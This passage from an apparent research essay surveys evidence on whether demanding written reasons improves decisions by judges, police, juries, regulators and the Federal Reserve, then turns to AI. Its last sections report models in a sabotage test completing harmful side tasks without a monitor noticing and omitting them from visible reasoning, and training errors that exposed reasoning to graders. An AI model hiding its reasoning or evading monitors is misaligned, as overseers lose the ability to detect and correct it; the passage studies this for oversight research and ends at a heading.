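| Wrote reasons first | 0.62 years | 0.96 years | 322 seconds | 64.4% |
| Waited first | 0.65 years | 0.98 years | 284 seconds | 65.7% |

Among judges who decided straight away, those who knew about the bribe gave sentences nearly three times as long as those who didn't, a gap of 1.3 years. Among judges who wrote their reasons first, the gap was about four months. When Liu asked the judges how often their feelings about the parties influenced their decisions, nearly three quarters answered never or only in extreme circumstances.

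Liu used a second case to check whether writing reasons had simply made the judges pay less attention to everything about the defendant, including things that ought to count. The defendant was a worker who had stolen from colleagues. Some judges read that he had recently left prison after an earlier theft, which Chinese law treats as a reason for a longer sentence. They added roughly a year for it under all three procedures. So writing reasons reduced the influence of the bribe but not that of the earlier conviction.

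The result is less certain than the averages suggest. Each group had only 20 to 30 judges, and a direct test of whether writing had narrowed the gap in sentences was only borderline significant. Knowing about the bribe raised the conviction rate by about 15 percentage points among judges who decided straight away and by about 14 points among those who waited. It lowered the rate by about three points among those who wrote. None of these differences in conviction rates was statistically significant.

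The writing itself also may not have mattered much, since a compulsory pause narrowed the gap in sentences by about the same amount. Liu's explanation is that writing works by making judges deliberate. If so, a court could get much of the benefit from a cooling-off period, which takes less work than an opinion but leaves nothing for an appeals court to examine.

### Before or after the decision

All the judges who wrote reasons in the robbery case did so before deciding. Liu's dissertation also describes an experiment in which every judge wrote reasons, some before deciding and some after.

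In this case, a poor man was taking his wife to hospital by motorcycle after her waters had broken when he hit someone, who then spent 56 days in hospital. The law required him to pay for the victim's lost income, which was more than he could easily afford. The judges could order full compensation or reduce it.

Of the 37 judges who wrote their reasons first, 24 ordered full compensation, compared with 14 of the 44 who decided first. The average award was about 183,000 yuan in the first group and 138,000 yuan in the second. The website showed the decision and the reasons on separate pages, so judges who decided first were already committed when they began to write.

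Those judges were also more confident (69% compared with 56%). Liu suggests they used the writing to convince themselves of a decision they had already made. That fits the results, though deciding first might also feel easier.

This is the clearest evidence that timing matters, but it comes from one case and 81 judges. The judges were attending a course on academic writing and may have taken written argument unusually seriously. Writing may also have worked partly by putting them in a legal frame of mind. In a different case, Liu asked some judges a hard question about a legal definition unrelated to the dispute. Their decisions also shifted as Liu had predicted, though the result was borderline.

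The published study also examined judges who delegate the writing of their reasons, as many do to law clerks. Liu found that this reinforced bias. A judge who delegates can make a decision without finding out whether they can justify it in writing, and then receives a competent argument for it.

At least one court now works this way with a language model. *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) describes a court in Shenzhen where the judge makes an initial decision, a model generates reasoning to support it, and the judge revises the text. Liu and Li expect this pattern to last. They don't measure whether the court's decisions became more biased. But a language model can probably write a presentable argument for either side faster than any clerk, so the judge has even less chance of discovering that a decision is hard to defend.

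### How a biased decision gets its reasons

If writing reasons only sometimes prevents a biased decision, it matters whether the text reveals the bias that remains. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, confirmed in new experiments that irrelevant facts could sway Chinese judges, then studied how the judges justified the results. Some interpreted a legal standard or concept to suit the outcome. Others adjusted their findings on whether a law applied, whether one event had caused another, or whether someone could have foreseen it, or they drew different conclusions from the same facts.

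These are ordinary legal arguments. In the robbery case, a judge could call the woman's pursuit part of the same emergency or a new and reckless act, and neither would look strange in an opinion. These experiments support the realists, at least for close cases.

In the best-known study of this kind, *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a fictitious appeal, modelled on a real one, at the international tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. A general had sent ammunition, fuel and other help to an armed group in Bosnia, knowing that it was attacking civilians. The judges had to decide whether this was enough to convict him of aiding and abetting the group's crimes, or whether the law also required him to have directed his help specifically at those crimes. Both sides agreed that he had not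 directed it at them, so the appeal depended on this one question of law.

The experiment varied both the law and the general. Some judges received an earlier decision by the same tribunal saying that the help must be specifically directed at a crime, and others received one saying that it need not be. Neither decision strictly settled the case. In one version, the general was a Croat who expressed deep regret for the bloodshed and later helped lead a reconciliation commission. In the other, he was a Serb who had mocked the tribunal and told it he regretted only that too few of Serbia's enemies had died.

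The earlier decision had no detectable effect, though law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the general's character. The choice of general changed the rate at which judges upheld the conviction by 45 percentage points. Spamann and Klöhn's *Online Appendix* lists all 32 decisions, in which 13 of 15 judges upheld the Serb's conviction but only seven of 17 upheld the Croat's. Three judges seem to have entered the wrong decision, since their reasons support the opposite one. Correcting those entries still leaves a gap of about 40 points.

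The judges' written reasons show almost no sign of this. The judges discussed the earlier decision, the wording of the statute and the danger of making it a crime to supply any ally at war. One judge mentioned the Croat's remorse in passing, while voting to convict him.

Several judges dealt with an inconvenient precedent by calling the relevant passage dicta, meaning remarks that the earlier court didn't need for its decision and so don't bind later courts. One judge who upheld the Serb's conviction used this argument to set aside a precedent that favoured the Serb. Another who upheld it admitted that the precedent against the Serb was only dicta and proposed that it "should be transformed into decisional law". One of the judges who acquitted the Croat had the same unfavourable precedent and concluded that there was enough disagreement to treat the question as open.

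Any of these judges might have been sincere, and each argument is respectable. Two judges who convicted the Croat also dismissed a favourable precedent as dicta. Nobody could identify a biased decision by reading one of the paragraphs, because the bias appears only in a comparison of the two groups.

The American judges wrote their reasons at the end, but the invitation had told them they would have to. Expecting to write a paragraph therefore did not prevent the gap. It might still have reduced the gap, but we can't tell, because there was no comparison group that decided without giving reasons. The judges also knew that their paragraphs would be confidential and that no higher court would review them.

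Later work casts doubt on the size of the effect. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and varied how sympathetic the parties were. They found no evidence that sympathy mattered, and at best weak evidence that the law did. The results may differ because a mocking war criminal arouses stronger feelings than a party to a car accident, or because the first study was small and overestimated the effect. The finding about precedent has held up better. In *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann and colleagues, 2021), 299 judges from seven countries decided a similar war crimes appeal. Precedent again had no effect, although the judges' written reasons differed from country to country.

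### Reasons for and against

An official who must write reasons usually has to defend only one result. In *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts*, Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018) tested asking for reasons on both sides. They mailed a short scenario to every professional judge in Sweden's municipal courts and to 738 lay judges, members of the public who sit alongside the professionals. In the scenario, a witness to a fight outside a cinema had served two years in prison for weapons offences. The judges had to say how much this damaged his credibility.

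Some participants first had to write down why the conviction might matter and why it might not. Usable answers came from 239 professionals and 372 lay judges.

Seven of the 143 professionals who gave no reasons thought that the conviction clearly or strongly damaged the witness's credibility, compared with none of the 96 who wrote reasons. But the share of professionals who thought the conviction irrelevant was almost the same, at 76% without reasons and 79% with them. Among lay judges, it was 63% without reasons and 61% with them. Zenker and colleagues estimated an 87% probability that writing reasons had led professionals to give the conviction less weight, and a 38% probability that it had done so for lay judges. Since 50% would mean the effect was as likely as not, even the figure for professionals is weak evidence.

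Most of the professionals ignored the conviction, so they had little bias to correct. There was also no agreed right answer. Zenker and colleagues treated giving the conviction less weight as an improvement, which is reasonable but open to argument.

A more serious problem is that judges could choose not to return the questionnaire. Far fewer professionals returned the version that asked for reasons, and the researchers excluded anyone who returned it without writing any. That left only judges willing to do the extra work in that group, and they may have been more careful to begin with. A larger study would be difficult, because this one already included more than a third of the professional judges it could have reached.

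The difference between professionals and lay judges may not be real. If it is, one possible explanation is that professionals know which considerations the law allows, so they more easily notice a bad reason once they have written it down. Another is that lay judges asked for reasons on both sides thought of more arguments against the witness. The data are too weak to choose between these explanations.

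### When the rule seems unjust

In the robbery case, a less biased decision was fairly clearly a better one. Often, though, the formal rule conflicts with fairness to the people involved. In *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, Katz and Zamir (2025) ran four experiments to test whether giving reasons makes people less willing to depart from the rule in such cases. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. According to Bar-Ilan University's *Judicial Decision Making*, a summary of Katz's research, judges who justified their decisions in writing tended to follow the formal rule more closely and rely less on their sense of fairness.

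Liu's motorcycle case fits this pattern, since judges who wrote their reasons first were more likely to make a poor man pay in full. Liu counts that as a success for deliberation over sympathy, but someone who thinks judges should temper harsh rules could call it a failure. "The statute requires it" is easy to write and hard to criticise, while a judge who writes "it would be cruel" can be asked what they will do in the next sad case. Giving reasons may therefore favour decisions that are easy to defend on paper, which are better only when the rule is good.

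Language models do not seem to respond similarly. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Katz and Zamir compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, using about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to do justice. Requiring reasons had little effect on their decisions. These are older models, and the researchers asked them for reasons but did not train them on those reasons. The study cautions against assuming that asking for reasons disciplines a model as it may discipline a judge, but it doesn't show what grading the reasons would do.

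### Which audiences make people think

Psychologists have studied the same problem under the name "accountability", the expectation that one may have to justify oneself to others. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the already large literature and asked when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse.

Philip Tetlock said in a 2017 interview with *Government Executive* that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. He said people think more self-critically when they expect to answer to an audience they respect and whose views they don't know, and when they feel no pressure to justify something they have already said or done.

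Each condition removes a way to avoid careful thought. People who know what their audience thinks can adopt a position it will accept, and those who have already committed themselves can look for arguments to defend what they did. If they can do neither, they have to imagine what various critics might object to, and they may find a real flaw. It also helps if, before they see the evidence, they learn that they will be accountable, because they then read it with those critics in mind.

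A judge's situation meets these conditions only in part. A trial judge often knows the appeals court's usual views and may write to satisfy it. Having an audience also doesn't always have an effect. Liu told some judges that law students at Peking University would discuss their decisions and reasons anonymously, and this did not detectably change their decisions. But the experiment had only about 50 judges, and they may not have cared much what students concluded in an anonymous discussion.

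The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) drew a similar lesson for American intelligence agencies after their failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraqi weapons. Its chapter on accountability argues that a remedy would need much more careful design than general demands for "greater accountability" suggest, and that agencies should first test it in controlled trials.

### Justifying an estimate

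Some later experiments cast doubt even on asking people to explain how they reached a judgement, a form of accountability that many psychologists had thought helpful. In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen had people estimate how poisonous invented bugs were from their legs, antennae, wings and spots. Each person made 250 estimates and learned the right answer after each one. In 20 trials chosen at random, some participants also had to explain their estimate well enough for another person to reproduce it. They were asked immediately after making the estimate, so they never knew beforehand which ones they would have to explain.

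In the first experiment, with 144 people, the features combined in a complicated way, and remembering similar bugs worked better than applying a rule. The researchers expected that explaining would push people towards rules and make them less accurate. In the second, with 110 people, the features added up, so explaining should have helped. Explaining made no clear difference in either experiment. On new bugs in the second experiment, the average error on a scale from 0 to 50 was 6.2 points for people who had explained their estimates and 5.8 for those who hadn't. The researchers calculated that the data were about eleven times as likely if explaining didn't improve accuracy as if it did. People who gave better explanations weren't more accurate either.

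In the bug experiments, participants became slightly less confident immediately after explaining themselves, but they did no better. Liu took a similar fall in confidence as a sign that judges were questioning their first instincts, and in the robbery case sentencing was also more consistent. Because confidence can fall without decisions improving, lower confidence is poor evidence that giving reasons has improved a decision.

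Hoffmann and colleagues also suggest why earlier studies looked more encouraging. Many compared people who had to justify how they reached a judgement with people who had to answer for the result. If answering for results makes people's judgements worse, explaining the process will look helpful even when it does nothing.

The experiments were very different from a courtroom. Participants earned money for accurate estimates and learned of their mistakes at once, so they already had good reason to think carefully, and they had no sympathy or dislike to overcome. *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a review of research methods, argues that only fairly realistic experiments with real judges are likely to reveal much about real courts. Even experiments with law students can give misleading results about judges. *Can law students replace judges in experiments of judicial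 decision making* (2024) gave the same experiment to 31 federal judges and 91 students from elite law schools. The judges' decisions were strongly associated with sympathy and not with the law, while the reverse was true for the students.

### How much timing explains

Writing reasons seems to help most before the decision is made. Liu's judges wrote before they decided, and so did the Swedish professionals, who may have benefited a little. The participants in the bug experiments explained estimates they had already made, and they did not improve. Delegated reasons, which a clerk writes to fit the judge's decision, made decisions worse. Tetlock's theory of accountability also predicts this pattern, which makes it more believable than any one of these small experiments would.

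Whether writing out reasons can change a decision depends on how committed the judge already is, and whether the reasons are written before the decision is only a rough guide to that. A judge can decide while reading the file and then write reasons to justify that decision before issuing it, as Hutcheson described. Judges on an appeals court usually vote before one of them writes the opinion, but they can change their votes while the draft circulates, so the result can still change if they can't justify it in writing.

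Timing doesn't explain all the results, since the Swedish lay judges also wrote first, with no sign of a benefit. The studies differ in other ways that could matter as much, such as how strong the bias was, whether the law gave a clear answer and whether the participants had legal training. Only the motorcycle experiment changed the timing and kept everything else the same. Until someone repeats it with more judges and cases, the importance of timing is a reasonable hypothesis with some direct support.

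The evidence is weakest on what matters most for training a model, which is how judges respond when their reasons are rewarded or penalised. These experiments asked judges for reasons but did not reward good ones or penalise bad ones. Most of the judges decided only one or two cases, so they had no chance to learn which reasons a critic would accept. An official who writes reasons for years, and sees some of them rejected, might become a better decision-maker or only a better writer of justifications. An hour-long experiment cannot show which happens. Field evidence on police stops and jury strikes comes closer.

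## Required reasons in policing, jury selection, regulation and central banking

New York police officers recorded nearly 700,000 street stops in 2011. American law lets an officer briefly detain and question someone if the officer can point to facts that suggest a crime. In New York, officers gave those facts on a form of check boxes and short fields. From 2008 to 2012, nearly nine in ten stops led to neither an arrest nor a summons.

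### A narrative for the supervisor

On 4 March 2013, lawyers suing the city over these stops asked a federal court to require a written explanation for each one, which they had wanted for ten years. The next day the department's chief of patrol, James Hall, ordered much the same thing. Officers already had to note the details of every stop in their notebooks, but they could keep the notes to themselves. Hall told them to photocopy the entry and give the copy to a supervisor after each shift.

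The order came so suddenly that officers had no time to prepare, which made its effect easier to measure. Mummolo (2018), in *Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform*, examined about 830,000 stops between 2008 and 2015 in which the officer suspected someone of illegally carrying a weapon. Whether the officer found a weapon is a fairly objective test of that suspicion, because a weapon is hard to fabricate. Before the order, officers found one in 3.5% of these stops, and that share had hardly changed for years. On the day of the order, it rose by one to five percentage points, depending on the statistical model.

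The share of stops that produced a weapon rose because officers made fewer stops. Estimates of the drop range from about 30 to 120 weapon stops a day, though the smallest are not statistically significant. The number of stops that produced a weapon did not change that day. At the old rate, officers would find 35 weapons in 1,000 stops. If the rate rose by two percentage points, they would find the same number in about 640 stops and stop about 360 fewer people.

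After the order, officers seem to have given up mainly the stops that were unlikely to produce a weapon. Cutting the number of stops would not by itself have raised the share that produced one. Weapon stops had already fallen sharply in 2012, and that share stayed about the same.

The order changed what officers did as well as what they wrote, but writing the notes may not have caused the change in behavior. Officers were already supposed to write them, though the lawyers suing the city argued that many didn't. The difference was that someone who could punish the officers now read the notes. One of the six officers Mummolo interviewed remembered thinking, "They're really watching us now." Another thought supervisors were "trying to find a reason to penalize us".

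The officers wrote their explanations after the stop, and in Liu's experiment with judges, writing reasons was less useful when it came after the decision. But the officers knew before each stop that they would have to explain it in writing, and they could avoid that by not making the stop.

Officers might also have changed their records more than their conduct. If they had relabelled failed weapon stops, stops for other suspected crimes should have increased, but those fell too. They might instead have left failed stops unrecorded, but that is riskier for uniformed officers, because the person they stop can identify them and complain, and Mummolo found nearly the same improvement among uniformed officers alone. Doubts about the records persist. *Simulating Reform* (2026) examines the persistence of stop-and-frisk in New York, although official figures show fewer than 10,000 stops a year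 by 2020.

The study's evidence is strongest for the first days after the order. The higher success rate lasted until at least the end of 2015, but by then the city had lost the lawsuit and had a new mayor and police commissioner. Officers also found far fewer weapons in those later years, which may or may not have been a delayed effect of the order. Mummolo found no sign of a jump in homicides. Officers had no chance by the first day to learn to write explanations that would satisfy a supervisor whatever had happened, and the study can't show whether they learned to do so later.

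Ticking a box had required much less of officers. The same tick can justify thousands of stops and gives a supervisor little to question, whereas a narrative commits the officer to details that a witness or camera footage might contradict. Some stock phrases have much the same weakness as a tick. Officers often justify a stop partly by describing the place as a high-crime area, and according to *The End of Intuition Based High Crime Areas*, lower courts have been "remarkably lax" about checking this and usually defer to the officer.

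### Reasons for removing a juror

The *Batson* rule depends on judges being able to detect discrimination from a lawyer's explanation for removing a juror. *Race-Based Judgments, Race-Neutral Justifications* (Sommers and Norton, 2007) tested this by asking college students, law students and practising lawyers to choose which of two prospective jurors to remove. One was familiar with police misconduct and the other was sceptical of statistics, and the researchers varied which of them was Black.

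Participants were more likely to remove a juror who was Black, but they rarely mentioned race. According to *Negotiating Peremptory Challenges*, a law review article that describes the results, 96% gave one juror's familiarity with police misconduct or the other's scepticism about statistics as their most important reason.

A prosecutor could sensibly object to either juror. Someone who knows a lot about police misconduct may distrust police witnesses, and someone who distrusts statistics may discount forensic evidence. Participants could therefore give a respectable reason for removing whichever juror they liked less. A judge who read one of these explanations would learn almost nothing about whether race had mattered.

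Participants avoided mentioning race even when they didn't know about the legal rule against using it. Some may have been hiding their motive, while others may not have noticed it, as Justice Marshall feared. In *The Influence of Racial Bias on Jury Selection and Potential Consequences*, a later experiment, 336 participants played the prosecutor. They were only slightly more likely to exclude a Black juror than a white one, and again gave neutral reasons. The difference disappeared when the researchers warned them not to use race. A direct instruction may therefore work better than a request for reasons, although an effect this small could also disappear by chance.

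Judges can assess a stated reason better when they can compare it with evidence that the person giving the reason can't change. *It's Still about Race* (DeCamp and DeCamp, 2020) describes *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005), in which prosecutors had removed 10 of the 11 Black members of a jury pool. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction after a side-by-side comparison of the jurors' answers under questioning showed that similar reasons applied to white people whom the prosecutors had not removed.

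Such successes seem uncommon. DeCamp and DeCamp still think discrimination is hard to prove in any single case, and quote a scholar who thought the rule would catch only "the most overtly discriminatory or impolitic lawyer".

### Reasons from the jury

Some European countries require jurors to explain their verdicts. In Spain, a jury of nine first answers a list of questions about the facts. A finding against the defendant needs seven votes, and one in the defendant's favour needs five. The jurors then give their verdict and briefly explain which evidence persuaded them. If the explanation is inadequate, the trial judge or a regional court can reverse the verdict.

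Spanish judges disagree about how fully jurors must explain their findings. Some expect a detailed account of how the jurors reached each finding, while others accept a general reference to the evidence. In one case, the jurors' stated reason for an acquittal was "witnesses".

In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights encouraged requirements that juries explain their verdicts when it found a trial unfair because the jury had not given sufficient reasons. A larger panel of the court upheld the decision in 2010 but added that a verdict without reasons can be valid if the defendant has other protections.

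Nobody knows whether these requirements improve verdicts. In *Reasoned Verdicts*, Burd and Hans (2018) report that no study has directly compared juries that give reasons with juries that don't. They conclude from broader psychological research that requiring reasons may do little or nothing to improve jurors' decisions, since people often work out their reasons after they have decided. They also worry that the requirement complicates the work of jurors and judges and makes the jury less independent. They would keep ordinary verdicts until research shows that the benefits outweigh these drawbacks.

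Their caution is reasonable, but the evidence behind it is indirect. Spanish jurors must settle the individual facts before they reach a verdict, so they may do some of their reasoning early enough to affect it. But they can ask a legally trained clerk to help them write the explanation, and Liu found that judges who delegated the writing of their reasons became more biased.

### Policy presented as science

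A duty to give reasons can also affect which reasons officials give. In the 1970s, Congress told federal agencies to limit toxic substances to levels that scientists judged safe, but science could only partly determine those levels. Wagner (1995), in *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation*, gives the example of formaldehyde. Experiments can show how many nasal tumours high doses cause in mice, but not what low doses do to people.

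Officials have to fill that gap with an assumption. One official might assume that the risk falls in proportion to the dose, and another that very small doses do no harm. The mouse data may fit both assumptions, but the two assumptions can lead to very different legal limits. Choosing between them partly means deciding how much risk the public should bear while the answer is unknown, and a toxicologist has no special authority to decide that.

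Wagner argued that agencies routinely presented such choices as scientific findings. Some officials did so without realising it, some did it knowingly, and some planned it from the start. An openly stated policy choice invites objections from industry, the public and Congress. A choice that looks like a scientific result is harder to object to, because usually only experts can tell where the science ends and the policy begins.

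Wagner lists judicial review among the pressures that encourage this. The threat of review is supposed to make agencies reveal their real grounds, but it also gives them an incentive to choose grounds that judges can't easily assess. The Securities and Exchange Commission had similarly used earlier court decisions in *Chenery*.

In Wagner's view, the pretence also slowed regulation, because experts kept debating questions that science could not settle. By 1987, agencies had set science-based limits for fewer than 15% of the toxic substances that a research office of Congress considered significant candidates for regulation. Where Congress let agencies base limits on what available technology could achieve, they issued about three times as many in the same time. That comparison fits Wagner's argument, but it is also easier to find out what a filter can remove than what a chemical does to people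 over a lifetime, which could explain part of the difference.

In a response titled *The Reverse Science Charade*, Conrad (2003), a lawyer for the American chemical industry's trade association, called Wagner's article one of the decade's most significant on environmental regulation. But Wagner relied on examples of particular regulations and an analysis of incentives, which can't establish how common the practice was or how much delay it caused.

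As a remedy, Wagner proposed requiring agencies to state where the science stops and the policy begins, and having courts check that they had drawn the line accurately. Wagner later warned in *The "Bad Science" Fiction* that popular reforms meant to ensure "good science" could further damage the regulatory process. The earlier argument suggests that demanding more science could cause such damage by giving agencies more reason to make their policies sound scientific.

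### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

In 1993, members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, learned that the public would be able to read their private discussions. The committee was given no new duty to explain itself.

Federal Reserve staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed the staff later erased the tapes. In October 1993, when the Federal Reserve was under pressure from Congress, most members discovered that the staff had kept typed transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members expected it to treat future meetings the same way. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned that if members had to worry about publication, the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

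*Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) used software to compare discussions in the four years before and after this discovery. At each meeting, members first presented their prepared views of the economy, then responded to Greenspan's proposal on interest rates. In these responses, the average member spoke 30% more words and used 45% more numbers after the discovery, but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Members gave longer speeches and argued with each other less. A separate study of the same change, *The effect of "sunshine" on policy deliberation* (Woolley and Gardner), also found fewer speakers per 100 words of transcript.

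The state of the economy and how staff edited the transcripts also changed in those years, so Hansen and colleagues compared newer and more experienced members at the same meetings. Newer members have less established reputations, so publication should affect them more. The table gives the estimated change for a member relative to a colleague with 20 more years of experience in the Federal Reserve.

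| | Prepared views of the economy | Discussion of the chairman's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers used | +48% | +78% |
| Statements made | No clear change | −34% |
| Questions asked | No clear change | −52% |
| Estimated probability of not dissenting | Not measured | +3.5% |

Hansen and colleagues see two effects here, discipline and conformity. Newer members brought more data and raised a wider range of topics in their prepared remarks, which suggests that they did more work beforehand. But once Greenspan had made his proposal, they joined in less, kept to fewer topics and became less likely to disagree with him.

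To judge which effect was larger, the researchers measured influence by checking how well the topics a member raised predicted what colleagues talked about later. Newer members gained influence over the committee, including Greenspan. The researchers conclude that discipline probably outweighed conformity, though they don't claim that interest-rate decisions improved.

The evidence for discipline is weaker than it first appears. Members may have quoted more numbers because they prepared better, or only because they wanted to look well prepared. The researchers also ran a check that treated October 1990 as the date of the change. Newer members' use of numbers in their prepared remarks rose by 47.5%, almost exactly as much as after the real change. This rise was not statistically significant, and the researchers attribute it to chance. In the discussion of Greenspan's proposal, the same check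 produced a change in the opposite direction, so the result there is more convincing.

Some disagreement may also have moved out of the transcripts. Calomiris (2020) argues that members now settle potentially embarrassing disagreements before the meeting. His figures imply that the governors, who work at the Federal Reserve's headquarters in Washington, cast 204 of the 373 dissenting votes from 1957 to 1993, but only four of the 76 from 1994 to 2013. The timing of this drop fits the release of the transcripts but doesn't show that the release caused it. Private bargaining among governors doesn't explain the changes among newer members, because Hansen and colleagues' main results became stronger when they left out every governor except Greenspan.

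The Bank of England tries to encourage discipline without conformity in its interest-rate committee. Members debate freely on the first day of a meeting and read out prepared statements on the second. In 2015, the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of only the second day, with an eight-year delay. Hansen and colleagues recommend this arrangement but did not test it. The arrangement resembles the proposal to keep a model's reasoning private and grade a separate account.

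### What the reviewer could check

These institutions gave very different people the job of judging the reasons.

| | Who reviews the reasons | What the reviewer can check them against | What a bad reason can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police stops | A supervisor, after every shift | Whether the officer found a weapon; complaints and cameras | Discipline |
| Removal of jurors | The trial judge, if the other side objects | Usually little; sometimes other jurors' answers | The removal, or later the conviction |
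| Limits on toxic substances | Courts, industry and the public | Research that only experts can assess | Delay, or a court order to start again |
| Spanish jury verdicts | The trial judge and a regional court | The evidence at the trial | The verdict |
| Federal Reserve discussions | Anyone, years later | What the economy did next | Reputation |

The best evidence that a demand for reasons improved decisions comes from the police, whose supervisors also learned whether the officer had found a weapon. A well-written explanation couldn't change the result of the search. In the juror experiment, the explanations gave no sign of which choices were biased. In *Miller-El*, judges saw through similar explanations because they had a second record to compare them with. The monitor in OpenAI's coding experiment was more like a judge without that record, since it had access to the model's reasoning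 but not its edits to the code.

The size of the penalty seems to matter less than the chance of detection. Losing a conviction is a serious penalty for a prosecutor, but it deters only those who expect a judge to recognise a false reason.

The five cases differ in too many ways to prove that the reviewer's evidence explains their different outcomes. None of the studies varied how much evidence reviewers had while keeping everything else the same. The juror experiment had no reviewer, so it shows how easily people find acceptable reasons but not how they would respond to a well-informed judge.

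Independent evidence also helps only with the question it bears on. Finding a weapon shows that the officer's suspicion was correct, but it doesn't show whether the officer would have suspected a white person who behaved the same way. That may be why the New York order reduced unsuccessful stops but showed no sign of closing the racial gap in how often stops found a weapon. A supervisor would have needed to compare many reports to see that gap, as the judges in *Miller-El* compared jurors.

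Scrutiny can also make people do less. New York officers made fewer stops, newer members of the Federal Reserve's committee asked fewer questions, and Wagner thought that presenting policy choices as science helped to delay limits on toxic substances. Doing less was mostly a gain when officers gave up stops that would have found nothing, but it is harmful when the public remains exposed to a dangerous chemical or a committee member doesn't raise a useful doubt. The New York order did nothing to detect harm from stops that officers should have made but didn't, because they had to explain only the stops they made.

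## How much grading of the reasoning does damage? Accidental cases in released models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both graded the reasoning of models they went on to release, but largely by accident, and they found out only afterwards. This makes the effects harder to measure than those of the order to New York's police officers, which was deliberate and took effect on a known day. The cases are still worth studying because they are more likely than OpenAI's coding experiment, which applied heavy pressure on purpose, to show what a small amount does.

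### Anthropic's errors

Redwood Research, a safety research group, reports in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that graders had access to Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic was unsure whether it wanted to prevent this. Redwood credits Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, with clearing this up. Anthropic (2025) had asked METR to review a pilot risk report on the model.

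By the time it trained Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic was trying to keep graders from seeing the model's reasoning during reinforcement learning. A technical error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). (An episode is one attempt at a task, from the prompt to the reward.) The affected episodes came disproportionately late in training, and in all of them a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse. Anthropic wrote in its *Sabotage Risk Report*, published the same month, that it did not train models in ways that would directly encourage their reasoning to look any particular way.

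Two months later, *Alignment Risk Update* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed a much larger error. In about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that only selected customers could use, the code that calculated the reward had access to the reasoning. In some cases, that code included preference models, which are models trained to grade responses. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, though Anthropic gave no percentage for either. Anthropic now wrote that it did not "generally" train models to make their reasoning look a particular way.

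The estimates changed again in August. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company's new figures, which he describes as lower bounds:

| Model | Training episodes with exposed reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

These figures count only episodes that Anthropic trained on, which may be why the figure for Mythos Preview is lower than before. Anthropic admitted that it had believed it had removed almost all such leaks before it found more. Webull, a trading platform that carries company news, reported that new controls are meant to bring the share below 0.1%. That limit is more than ten times the share in the error that Anthropic first disclosed for Opus 4.6.

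### Did the exposure make Claude less open?

Some evidence comes from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model is told to complete a long, ordinary job and a harmful side task without arousing a monitor's suspicion. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning in 74% of cases, and Opus 4.6 in 26%. Opus 4.6 completed the side task undetected 18% of the time, more often than earlier models.

With its reasoning turned off, Opus 4.6 evaded the monitor less often than Opus 4.5 did (16% compared with 26%). When both models could plan in a scratchpad hidden from the monitor, they did about equally well. The change therefore seems to lie in what Opus 4.6 wrote where the monitor could read it, not simply in greater skill at sabotage.

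In the system card, Anthropic gave two possible explanations for why its newer models stayed silent about side tasks. The models had learned early in training from reasoning written by older models, and they sometimes wrote reasoning-like text in their answers, where graders did score it. Anthropic traced the first influence back through several generations to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. But both explanations also apply to Opus 4.5, so they explain the difference between the two models only if the effects had grown stronger.

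Mythos Preview completed the side task undetected in about 3.8% of attempts with long reasoning, up from roughly zero for earlier models. In April, Anthropic did not know whether the exposed reasoning had contributed to the increase. By August, according to Mowshowitz, it believed that the exposure had made Mythos Preview substantially harder to monitor, although it saw no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful.

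That is the strongest evidence so far that accidental grading can do real harm, but it is not conclusive. Mythos Preview was also far more capable than its predecessors, and might have been better at following an instruction to be discreet however Anthropic had trained it. A reader of Redwood's article suggested comparing the model's control over its reasoning on software tasks, which the error did not affect, with its control on the kinds of task the error did affect. A difference would suggest that the exposure was the cause, but finding none would tell us little, because a habit learned on office work could easily spread to programming.

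Anthropic also checked whether its models hid information in the wording of their reasoning. It trained one copy of Opus 4.6's base model on the original reasoning from 11,000 mathematics problems and another on paraphrases, which would have erased most hidden codes. The two copies did about equally well. This is good evidence against hidden codes in the models' mathematical reasoning, but the test would not detect a model that leaves information out.

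Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Claude models write out significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, and that Anthropic's training is largely responsible. But he doubts that the accidents are the main cause. Like Anthropic, he suspects that the examples of older reasoning and the blurred line between reasoning and answer played a role. He also thinks this kind of pressure mostly makes a model less likely to write down thoughts it doesn't need to, and does little to help it solve hard problems without writing out its reasoning.

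### OpenAI's error

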